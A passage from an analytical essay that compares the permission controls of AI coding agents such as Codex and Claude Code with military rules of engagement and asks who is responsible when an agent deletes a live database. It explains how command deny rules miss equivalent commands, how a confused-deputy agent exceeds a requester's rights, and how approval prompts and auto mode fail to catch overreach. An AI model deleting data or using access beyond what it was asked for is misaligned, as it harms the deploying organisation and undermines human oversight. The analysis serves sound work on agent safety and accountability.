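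The bank's deletion command would therefore stop for approval, because it has to contact Amazon over the network. Codex would stop a harmless request to list the databases for the same reason. This protects the bank well until somebody turns on network access for the agent's commands. Codex can restrict traffic to particular internet addresses, but Amazon's database service receives requests to list and delete databases at the same address. An administrator who opened that address so the agent could look at the database would also have opened it to deletion requests. A user can also choose full access with no approvals, and then neither control would stop the deletion command.

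OpenAI also decides which policies deployers can choose from. Until August 2026, one option was "untrusted", under which Codex ran known-safe commands that only read data and asked about the rest. OpenAI removed it in version 0.149. Blake Crosley, a developer who tested the change, reports in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) that Codex will no longer start if a configuration still contains the old setting. That is better than silently switching to a looser policy. But he found no direct replacement for customers who had let the agent write files while asking about each risky command. Five days after the change, OpenAI's documentation still showed the old setting, so an administrator who followed it would have ended up with an agent that did not start.

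Administrators can configure Codex through managed defaults and requirements. Managed defaults are starting values that users can change during a session. Requirements are limits that users cannot override, and the command rules an administrator sets in them can forbid a command or require approval for it, but cannot allow it. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the product's menu shows modes that the organisation does not permit as disabled.

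Requirements can still fail to apply. An organisation can have Codex download them from OpenAI when a user signs in, but as of June 2026, Codex ran without them if it had no valid saved copy and could not fetch a new one. An administrator might reasonably expect a rule that users "can't override" to apply at all times. OpenAI documents the exception, and administrators can avoid depending on the download by also placing a requirements file on each machine. But OpenAI chose to let Codex run without the requirements, and if an agent did harm in such a session, that choice would deserve as much attention as anything the bank did.

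Organisations can also set different requirements for different groups. If an engineer belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching set of requirements, even if the second restricts something the first doesn't mention. For example, if a bank forbade full access for everyone who handles customer data, that rule wouldn't apply to an engineer who also belonged to a group listed earlier.

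Codex resolves conflicts between command rules much as Claude Code does, by applying the strictest matching rule, but the two products handle files differently. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system for Codex, still in testing in July 2026, in which a more specific file entry overrides a more general one. An administrator can deny access to a documents folder and then permit writing in one folder inside it. In Claude Code, once a rule blocks a whole folder, neither an allow rule nor an exception in the list of deny rules can reopen anything inside it. Somebody who knows one product well could easily misread a configuration for the other.

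OpenAI uses Codex itself, so it is both developer and deployer, as Amazon is with Kiro. *Running Codex safely* explains that OpenAI requires its staff to keep Codex inside a sandbox. A managed network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI has evidently not left all this to each engineer's judgment, which is some evidence of what a careful deployer ought to do. A bank with fewer specialists might need longer to reach the same standard, but it could copy much of the configuration.

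### Commands that a rule fails to recognise

Command rules in both products compare a pattern with the text of a command, so a rule may block one command and miss another that has the same effect. Most programs accept the same instruction in more than one form, and a script can do the same work without using the usual command. Both products reduce this problem by splitting simple chains of commands and checking each part, but neither recognises every equivalent. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a command "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends its sandbox or a custom check for restrictions that must hold.

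Rules of engagement have less of this problem because people interpret them. A captain forbidden to use disabling fire would understand that the ban applies to every gun, whereas a text pattern covers only what its author thought to write down and what the software was built to recognise.

The rule's author has less excuse for the gap than the product's maker when the maker has explained the limit and offered something stronger. Protecting a bank's live database is a job for a professional, who should read the documentation and test the rule. Codex makes testing fairly easy, because an author can attach examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule.

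But no rule's author can list every form a command might take, and the developer is better placed to reduce the gap. It chose to match text, it can study which commands its model tends to write, and one improvement to the software helps every customer. It also chose the word "deny", which suggests a firmer barrier than a text pattern provides. A fair division would hold the deployer responsible if, after a clear warning, it relied on a text rule alone to protect something important. It would hold the developer responsible if the software missed a form that the documentation had led the rule's author to think it covered, or if a competent administrator was unlikely to find the warning. Responsibility seems likely to fall on the deployer more often, since Anthropic's warning is on the same page as the rules.

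### The access rights of the cloud account

The last layer is outside the agent. Before deleting the database, Amazon's cloud service checks whether the account making the request has permission to delete it. The wording of the command no longer matters, because `aws`, Terraform and a home-made script all have to send the deletion request to the same service, and all fail if the account lacks permission. This layer is the best place to forbid an action the agent should never take.

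The bank's cloud administrators control these rights, and neither the agent's developer nor the model can grant new ones. But the agent often works with the engineer's access, as Kiro did in December 2025. This can easily happen with Codex, because programs often get passwords and access keys from environment variables, which are values that a computer passes to each program it starts. According to OpenAI's *示例配置* ("Sample configuration"), commands that Codex runs receive all of the user's environment variables by default, and an optional filter for names containing words such as KEY or SECRET is off. If the bank knows that it needs to limit this access, it can exclude the variables that hold Amazon credentials or give the agent a separate account that can read databases but not delete them.

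The access rights in this layer can also be hard to see in full, because an engineer may have collected them over several years and projects without anyone keeping track of the total. The over-broad role in the Kiro case suggests that this can happen even at the company that runs the cloud service. The agent software does not ordinarily check those rights beforehand either, so the agent may not detect that it can delete a database until it has deleted one.

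| Layer | Who controls it | Effect on the deletion | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Developer | Makes the proposal more or less likely | No general ban on deleting databases |
| Usage policy | Developer, through a contract with the customer | Does not check individual commands | Ordinarily no ban on deleting one's own data |
| Instructions to the model | Developer, deployer and end user | Make the proposal more or less likely | Nothing about this database until somebody writes it |
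| Agent software's permissions | Developer, who builds the checks and picks the starting mode | Enforced by software | Claude Code: a second model reviews the command. Codex: asks before using the network |
| Managed settings | Deployer's administrators | Enforced by the agent software | Empty |
| User's own settings | End user, within the managed limits | Enforced by the agent software | Empty, though answers to prompts can add rules |
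| Account's access rights | Deployer's cloud administrators | Enforced by the cloud service | Often the same rights as the engineer |

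## Who may loosen, tighten or withhold a permission

After a bank sets its coding agent's permissions, its staff will soon want to change them. An engineer may want a rule loosened because the agent stops too often, or an administrator may want one tightened after reading about another organization's deleted database. Armed forces get similar requests from units in the field. Almost any commander may tighten a rule, but loosening one usually requires approval from a higher authority.

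### Commanders may restrict the rules but not exceed them

Cole and colleagues say that commanders may restrict the rules of engagement (ROE) they receive, but may not authorise their forces to go beyond them. A captain who has permission to fire warning shots may forbid them at night, but may not add disabling fire to the ROE, however useful it would be. The people who approved the ROE may have been considering a treaty, a negotiation or an ally's objections unknown to the captain, and tightening the rules is unlikely to interfere with any of those.

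A retained rule works within that limit. The higher commander's approval can cover a single occasion, a period, an area or a mission. Commanders generally ask for it by the quickest suitable means and confirm it formally afterwards, so an investigator should later be able to find out who approved what.

Commanders at every level who think a rule is unclear or unsuitable must also ask about it at once. This puts some of the responsibility for a badly written rule on the people who receive it. In the sample order against the fictional country Alpha, one rule permitted deadly force for the mission and another withheld permission for disabling fire. A captain who noticed the conflict but didn't raise it until a sailor had died could not put all the blame on the drafters.

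### One request from start to finish

Cole and colleagues use the same fictional operation to show how the rules get changed. Warships from another country, Bravo, have been harassing the force, and Bravo is letting smugglers use its territorial sea. The operation's commander wants two more rules. Rule 20 D would permit force, including deadly force, to counter force used to interfere with the mission. Rule 50 F would let ships enter Bravo's territorial sea to disrupt the smuggling.

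| Message | Sender and recipient | Effect on the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| ROE request (ROEREQ) | Operation's commander to the commander of the multinational force | Asks for 20 D and 50 F |
| ROE authorisation (ROEAUTH) | Force commander to the operation's commander | Grants 20 D, refuses 50 F |
| ROE implementation (ROEIMP) | Operation's commander to the task force | Puts 20 D into effect, reports the refusal of 50 F |

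A commander requesting rules has to explain why they are needed and what will happen without them. The sample request gives reasons but omits the consequences, which the force commander would presumably want to know before sending warships into another country's waters. The force commander refuses 50 F because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending. A ship's crew off Bravo's coast might well not know that, which is a good reason to send such requests up the chain of command.

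Why the commander needed 20 D is less clear, since the force already had 20 C, which permits deadly force to accomplish the mission. According to *Rules of Engagement*, American units can also request authority they already have, and lawyers at a higher headquarters may decide that the request is unnecessary. An unnecessary request loses a little time, but a commander who wrongly assumes the authority exists may kill somebody without it.

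The sample authorisation approves rule 20 C in its opening paragraph but lists 20 D among the new rules. This slip does little harm, because these messages must print the full text of each rule. Each message also repeats every rule still in force, so commanders need to keep only the latest one.

At the last stage, the operation's commander may add guidance, tighten a rule or withhold it. If a sailor died because the crew lacked 20 D, an investigator could tell from the messages whether the operation's commander had never asked for it, had asked but been refused by the force commander, or had received it and withheld it.

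### American supplemental measures

The American standing rules include a catalogue of supplemental measures, extra rules that commanders can request or add for a particular mission. Some need approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense, and others need approval from a combatant commander. Commanders further down can use the rest unless a superior withholds that power.

The measures reserved for the top of the chain of command generally permit a weapon or tactic that is otherwise off limits, while lower commanders can use their own measures only to add restrictions. Lower commanders seldom need to loosen the rules, because the standing rules already let them use most lawful weapons.

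*Rules of Engagement* gives the example of a task force commander whose superiors have put no limit on unobserved indirect fire, such as shelling a target that nobody is watching. The commander can restrict it for everyone under their command. But an American commander who tightens rules that the Secretary of Defense approved must notify the Secretary, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as soon as practicable.

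This duty makes sense because tightening a rule can also be dangerous. Troops who lose their artillery support may die without it, and a Secretary who approved the artillery might keep planning as though they still had it. The notice also records who withdrew the support. No commander can take away a unit's right to defend itself by tightening the rules, although a unit's commander may limit how its individual members do so.

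Requests to loosen a rule go up the chain of command, and any headquarters on the way can turn them down. An officer well below the Secretary may therefore refuse a request, and that officer is responsible for the refusal. The chapter advises special care with requests that need approval from the President or the Secretary, since senior officials have already thought hard about those measures. A unit has the best chance of approval if it can point to a mission that earlier planners could not have foreseen. The chapter also recommends careful formatting, which shows reviewers that the unit knows the process.

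### The complaint that approval is too slow

Major Candace Valentine, a military lawyer, argues in the Marine Corps Gazette (2025) that this process takes too long and depends too heavily on communications. She imagines a captain holding a small Japanese island who has been out of contact with headquarters for two days. A trawler offshore is interfering with his radio, armed aircraft are passing overhead, and threatening messages are arriving on his phone. In her view, slow approval did little harm when American forces fought insurgents, because they could always call headquarters and rarely needed anti-ship or anti-aircraft weapons. Against a country as well equipped as China, she expects that they would sometimes be unable to call and would need those weapons more often.

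Her remedy is to approve some authorities in advance and have them "spring" into effect under set conditions, such as a unit becoming isolated. The senior officer would then be responsible for choosing the conditions, and the captain for judging whether they had arisen.

Valentine acknowledges that junior officers lack experience, that isolated units might work at cross purposes, and that one of them might start a war by accident. She replies that conditions and training can limit these dangers, and that the captain could already escalate under the existing self-defence rules. The self-defence argument is fully convincing only if the new authorities go no further than those rules, in which case there would be little reason to have them. She gives no figures for how long requests take or how often a late answer has harmed a unit, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

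### The same rules applied to AI agents

Managed settings come close to the military rule. A bank's engineer can add a ban on running Terraform but cannot lift the bank's own ban on deleting databases. Without managed settings, the military rule largely doesn't apply. An engineer can put Claude Code into `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips nearly all approval prompts, although Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. A user's own settings file can also disable that mode, but the user can then re-enable it.

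An engineer who tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command in effect requests, authorises and applies a new rule with a single keystroke. Some prompts also let the engineer accept and switch to auto mode in the same answer.

Claude Code limits the damage a hurried answer can do. It offers to stop asking only if the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow, and approvals for file changes expire when the session ends. On most prompts the engineer can also add a comment to a plain yes or no. If the engineer refuses, Claude receives the comment as the reason, much as the force commander gave a reason for refusing 50 F. But the engineer cannot add a comment to an answer that saves a rule or lasts for the rest of the session, and an investigator would most want a reason for those answers.

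Few agent products seem to require anything like an ROEREQ, with a written justification and a separate approver, before a user widens an agent's authority, but an organisation can build its own process. A team that keeps its shared Claude Code settings under version control has a record of who changed which line and when, and can require a second person to review each change. For single actions, a bank could write a hook that blocks any deletion until a named manager agrees.

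That hook would be a true retained rule, much like the approval by two people that reportedly did not apply to Kiro's change.

The duty to ask about an unclear rule is harder to reproduce. Claude Code has a mechanical version for commands: in Manual mode, if it cannot fully parse a command, it asks for approval rather than assuming that the command only reads data. But an organisation has to rely on the model to notice that an engineer's request is ambiguous, or that a rule probably doesn't mean what its author intended, because this check cannot detect either problem. Unlike a soldier who keeps quiet about an ambiguous order, a model that guesses has no duty to neglect, so the question of responsibility passes to the developer who trained it and the people who relied on it. Even a model that asks will normally ask the engineer, who may not know whether the bank wants to keep an old database.

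Organisations could also copy the American duty to report a tighter rule. If an engineer blocks an agent from reading the monitoring system, perhaps as a precaution, the agent might release a faulty update and never see the errors it caused. Administrators who were counting on the agent to check for errors would want to know about the block.

### Agents that give work to other agents

An agent can pass part of its task to another agent, along with permission to do it, so the chain of permission may include no people after the first link. By the military rule, the second agent could have less authority than the first but never more. Anthropic's constitution has much the same rule, that authority cannot grow as it is passed down. If an approval reaches Claude through another agent that had no power to give it, Claude should treat it only as a report that somebody approved.

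A problem arises when the second agent has wider access than the first. Suppose the bank's coding agent cannot delete databases but can send requests to a maintenance agent whose account can. The coding agent asks it to clear the reports database, and the maintenance agent does so. The cloud service allows this because the request comes from an account with permission to make it. Security engineers call the maintenance agent a "confused deputy" because it has used its own authority on behalf of a party that lacked it.

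The bank could prevent this by making the maintenance agent work with the requester's rights, or by checking those rights before each deletion. If it did neither, most of the fault would lie with whoever connected the two agents, since each agent stayed within its own permissions.

Claude Code lets administrators write rules about the helper agents that an agent starts, such as blocking any that run on a particular model. But Anthropic warns that these rules match only settings the agent specifies, so a rule blocking a model doesn't apply if the agent starts a helper without naming a model.

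### Permission from someone who lacks the authority

Security testers also have rules of engagement, a document listing what a client will let them try to break into. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences, and the Dallas County courthouse was on the list. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the building in the early hours of 11 September and set off an alarm. They showed the responding deputies a letter of authorisation, but the sheriff arrested them because the courthouse belonged to the county and, in his view, the state had no authority to let anyone break into it.

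Prosecutors charged both men with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it before trial in January 2020, so no judge or jury in the criminal case decided whether the sheriff was right about the state's authority. The men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

If he was right, two people went to jail for doing what their client had asked. The client would then deserve most of the blame for the break-in, because it gave a permission it had no authority to give. The testers would deserve some too, since professionals should ask who owns a building before they break into it.

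An AI agent is in a worse position to ask whose permission it needs. An engineer may tell it to restart a server that belongs to another team, and if the engineer's account has access, the command will work even if the engineer had no authority to approve the restart. Similarly, the testers' success in getting into the courthouse did not show whose permission they needed.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, concerns a permission that comes from a customer. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop using a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California computer-fraud laws. It alleged that Perplexity passed Comet off as an ordinary browser and carried on after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity answered that the agent works for the customer and should have the same access.

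In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an early order made before a trial has settled the facts. She thought Amazon was likely to succeed because the agent had permission from customers, but not from Amazon, to enter the customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had reasoned similarly in 2016 in Facebook's lawsuit against a company called Power Ventures. The judges imagined a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank could throw the man out even though his friend had lent him the key. Later in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit put Judge Chesney's order on hold.

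An end user's approval doesn't settle whether an agent was acting with permission, because the owner of a website or server may also have a say. Perplexity has a point that people have always been able to ask someone else to do their shopping, and Amazon has commercial reasons to want humans to view its pages. But customers' rights over their Amazon accounts come largely from Amazon's terms, and customers cannot pass on more rights than those terms give them.

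### Anthropic and the defence department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, disagreed over which of them could set the outermost limit on a military AI system. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for the department's work was looser than the commercial one. It permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

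The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and set a deadline of 27 February.

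Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company, and the department formally designated it a supply chain risk. The statute Hegseth cited defines that as a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

Both sides accepted the law as a limit but disagreed about who could set a stricter one. In an army, the government and its commanders do that, and the department did not think a company should share that power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

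The department also had a practical objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. This arrangement would closely resemble a retained rule, with a company in place of the higher commander. It would also have the weakness Valentine complains of, because a unit that has lost contact cannot call anyone. Michael took the requirement as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy. Agreeing on exceptions in advance might have met the practical objection, but it would not have answered Thayer's.

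Anthropic justified its limits partly by its knowledge of the product. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding how the models fail. A developer is well placed to say this, and a commander deciding how much error to accept would need to hear it. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible a degree of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a political judgment, on which a software company has no special authority, though it is a good reason for declining to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

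The supposed veto was also weaker than the dispute suggested. Judge Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. If an officer had used the military version for a forbidden purpose, the policy would not have stopped the officer, though Anthropic could have complained of a broken contract and disclaimed much of the blame. Limits built into a model, by contrast, can block a request directly. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

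Allied forces already handle differences like this by giving a task to a country whose own rules permit it. As long as the developer can refuse to sell and the deployer can refuse to buy, anything they do together must satisfy the stricter party's rules. Hegseth warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would take away the developer's ability to refuse.

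In January 2026 he had also ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. If a developer accepts it, the department alone decides which lawful uses to allow. The department would then struggle to blame the developer for a use the developer had advised against, although the developer would still be responsible for defects in the model.

The courts have ruled mostly on how the government treated Anthropic, and less on who should set the limit. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply-chain statute. She also noted that nobody disputes the department's freedom to choose its AI supplier.

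The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a separate challenge under a different supply-chain law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within that law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the two courts applied different statutes, one ruling does not cancel the other, but they are hard to reconcile on the constitutional claims.

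On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

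## Whether approving an action makes the user responsible

Suppose an agent deletes a database after an engineer answers "Yes" to its approval prompt. The engineer should answer for the deletion if they saw the proposed action, understood it, could have refused it and approved it, much as a commander answers for a strike he approved. But a record of the click shows only that a prompt appeared and somebody accepted it.

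### Whether the user saw the action

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93 per cent. Neither figure alone is evidence that users are careless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and an attentive engineer would approve those too. It also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, but a plan gives an engineer much more to disagree with than a single command does.

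A more informative test includes a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

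| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automated check would have stopped six more commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The study has several weaknesses. The testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, or less careful because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, so some of the decline could come from differences between sessions. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode wrongly blocked in this study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per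 cent. This is probably a minor problem, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. More seriously, Anthropic was comparing its own product with the prompts it was about to replace. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they are good reasons not to treat 13.6 per cent as the rate at which engineers catch dangerous commands at work.

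Independent surveys cannot measure that rate either, because they rely on self-reports, but they do suggest that inattention is common. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

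Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent did this, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An engineer's reputation for careful code review is therefore weak evidence of whether they read a particular approval prompt.

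### Whether the user could refuse

This premise is true of almost any single prompt, because refusing takes one keystroke, but it gets weaker as the prompts multiply. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. The paper attributes this choice to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have had to answer.

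The engineer usually doesn't control how many prompts appear or how much time there is to read them, because the developer decides which actions trigger a prompt and the employer sets the deadlines. An employer that tracks how much its staff use AI, as Amazon did, also makes it harder for an engineer to stop using an agent that prompts too often.

### Whether the user understood the action

Approval prompts typically show a command and leave the user to work out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports. The bank's deletion command is easier to read, but an engineer who has never managed a database might not realise that `--skip-final-snapshot` means there will be no final backup.

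Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether they understand what they are approving. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73 per cent of respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6 per cent had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something other than what they expected.

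Better information may help users review actions more carefully. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. But careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people who do not write software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote plain-language rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group that wrote rules blocked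 the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer.

The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The categories were in everyday language, so technical confusion can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may have seen no harm in an action during a simulation, or may not have compared it with their original request.

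People who approved each action in Yan's experiment did slightly better than the automated reviewer (calculated by subtraction), the opposite of Anthropic's result. Yan did not test Anthropic's check, and an action outside the task is not necessarily dangerous. Still, 18 decisions in a day is far fewer than many engineers face in a morning, and people may judge actions much better when they get fewer prompts.

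### Whether the user approved the action

A user can approve an action long before the agent proposes it. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. An engineer who allowed every Python command in March has nominally approved a Python script that deletes a database in June.

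Anthropic's automated check requires more specific consent. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. To lift a block of this kind, the user's message must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, such an approval normally covers one action. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules while it runs. If a rule allowing Python in general is too vague for the software to treat as consent to a particular command, an investigator assigning blame for that command should not treat it as consent either. The engineer should still answer for having written such a broad rule, but that is a different and usually smaller fault than choosing to delete the database.

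### What a click can establish

Approving an action does make the user responsible in some cases. If a prompt plainly says that the agent will delete a bank's live database, and an engineer with the knowledge and time to judge it approves, the engineer deserves most of the blame. An engineer who approves carelessly is still part of the cause and has to explain the approval. But being on the sixtieth prompt of the morning is a real explanation, and an investigator who hears it should look at whoever decided that an engineer would answer that many. A developer or employer who knows how often people miss dangerous commands cannot reasonably make a prompt the only protection for something important.

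Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a more formal kind of approval in the late 2000s. His software design for armed military robots included a "responsibility advisor", which would show the operator before a mission what the robot had authority to do under the rules of engagement. The operator would have to accept responsibility explicitly before the robot could use lethal force, so it would be settled in advance who would answer for the mission. Amazon's warning that users are responsible for everything Kiro does also assigns responsibility in advance, but it gives users far less information about what they are accepting.

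Accepting responsibility doesn't give anyone more control, though. If Arkin's robot had mistaken a farmer for a fighter, the operator might have had no way to detect the mistake, and investigators could still have stopped once they found that the operator had accepted responsibility.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even though the operator had little control over what it did. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators and pilots than on the systems they had struggled to understand.

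An approval prompt can easily put an end user in this position, because the agent chooses the action, the developer chooses how to describe it, and the user gets a few seconds to catch the mistake. However, Elish's idea describes how blame can be misplaced, and the person nearest the accident may still be at fault.

Some users have a great deal of control and give it up. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, which turns off nearly all prompts. Users can start this mode with an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, whose name warns them of the danger. Ignorance also doesn't seem to be the usual reason for inattentive approval. Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with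 43 per cent of those who reported no such knowledge. The association remained after they adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. It doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, but it makes ignorance of the risks a less plausible excuse for many of those who approve actions without close review.

Users who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is a sensible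 way to supervise an agent that is slowly rewriting a program in the wrong style, but it is much less useful against a deletion, which may finish before anyone can interrupt it.

An engineer who knowingly turns off the approval prompts on a machine with access to a live database therefore deserves real blame, and more than a colleague who missed one bad command among hundreds. The same choice may be reasonable in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. The bank shares the blame if its administrators could have disabled the no-prompt mode on machines with live access but didn't.

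### When the developer's check replaces the click

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, an option in which Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf" (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, to give their administrators time to review the change.

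That difference soon ended. On 28 September, according to Anthropic's Claude Code changelog (2026), auto mode became the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, unless someone had configured another mode. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

Suppose the bank's agent, running in auto mode on the default settings, deletes the reports database when the engineer asked only for a repair. The engineer saw no prompt and approved nothing, so two premises of the argument for blaming the user are false. Anthropic chose the model that let the command run and wrote the rules that model applied. Anthropic describes the check as "a substitute for a human approver", and whoever supplies the substitute should have to explain its decisions.

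One could object that auto mode is a safety feature like automatic brakes, which leave the driver responsible for driving. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If developers took the blame for everything a safeguard missed, they would have a reason to build fewer safeguards.

This objection is strong for the quarter of sessions that previously started with no prompts, because the check adds a safeguard where there was none. It is weaker for an engineer who used to read every command, because auto mode replaces a working safeguard with a fallible one. Anthropic concedes that for that engineer the change is "arguably a regression". The objection also applies mainly to penalties. A duty to explain why the check allowed a deletion burdens a developer much less than a duty to pay for the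 deletion, and would probably improve the check.

Anthropic has already given some of that explanation. When it described how auto mode worked, it reported that in tests the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic later compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is suggestive at best, because a model graded the harm, the data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

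Explaining a single decision is harder. In the original design, a fast first stage answers only yes or no, and the model writes out its reasoning only if that stage flags the action. Most allowed actions therefore have no recorded reasoning. An engineer who clicked "Yes" can at least explain why, even if the reason was poor.

Anthropic doesn't take on all the responsibility either, because it lets an organisation tell the check which systems to trust, add its own rules or replace the built-in ones. Engineers can add exceptions, which may override some of the organisation's blocks but not its absolute ones. If the check fails to stop a deletion, who should explain it first would depend on which of these settings let it through.

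| Why the deletion went ahead | Who should explain it first |
|---|---|
| The check misjudged an action that its built-in rules cover | Anthropic |
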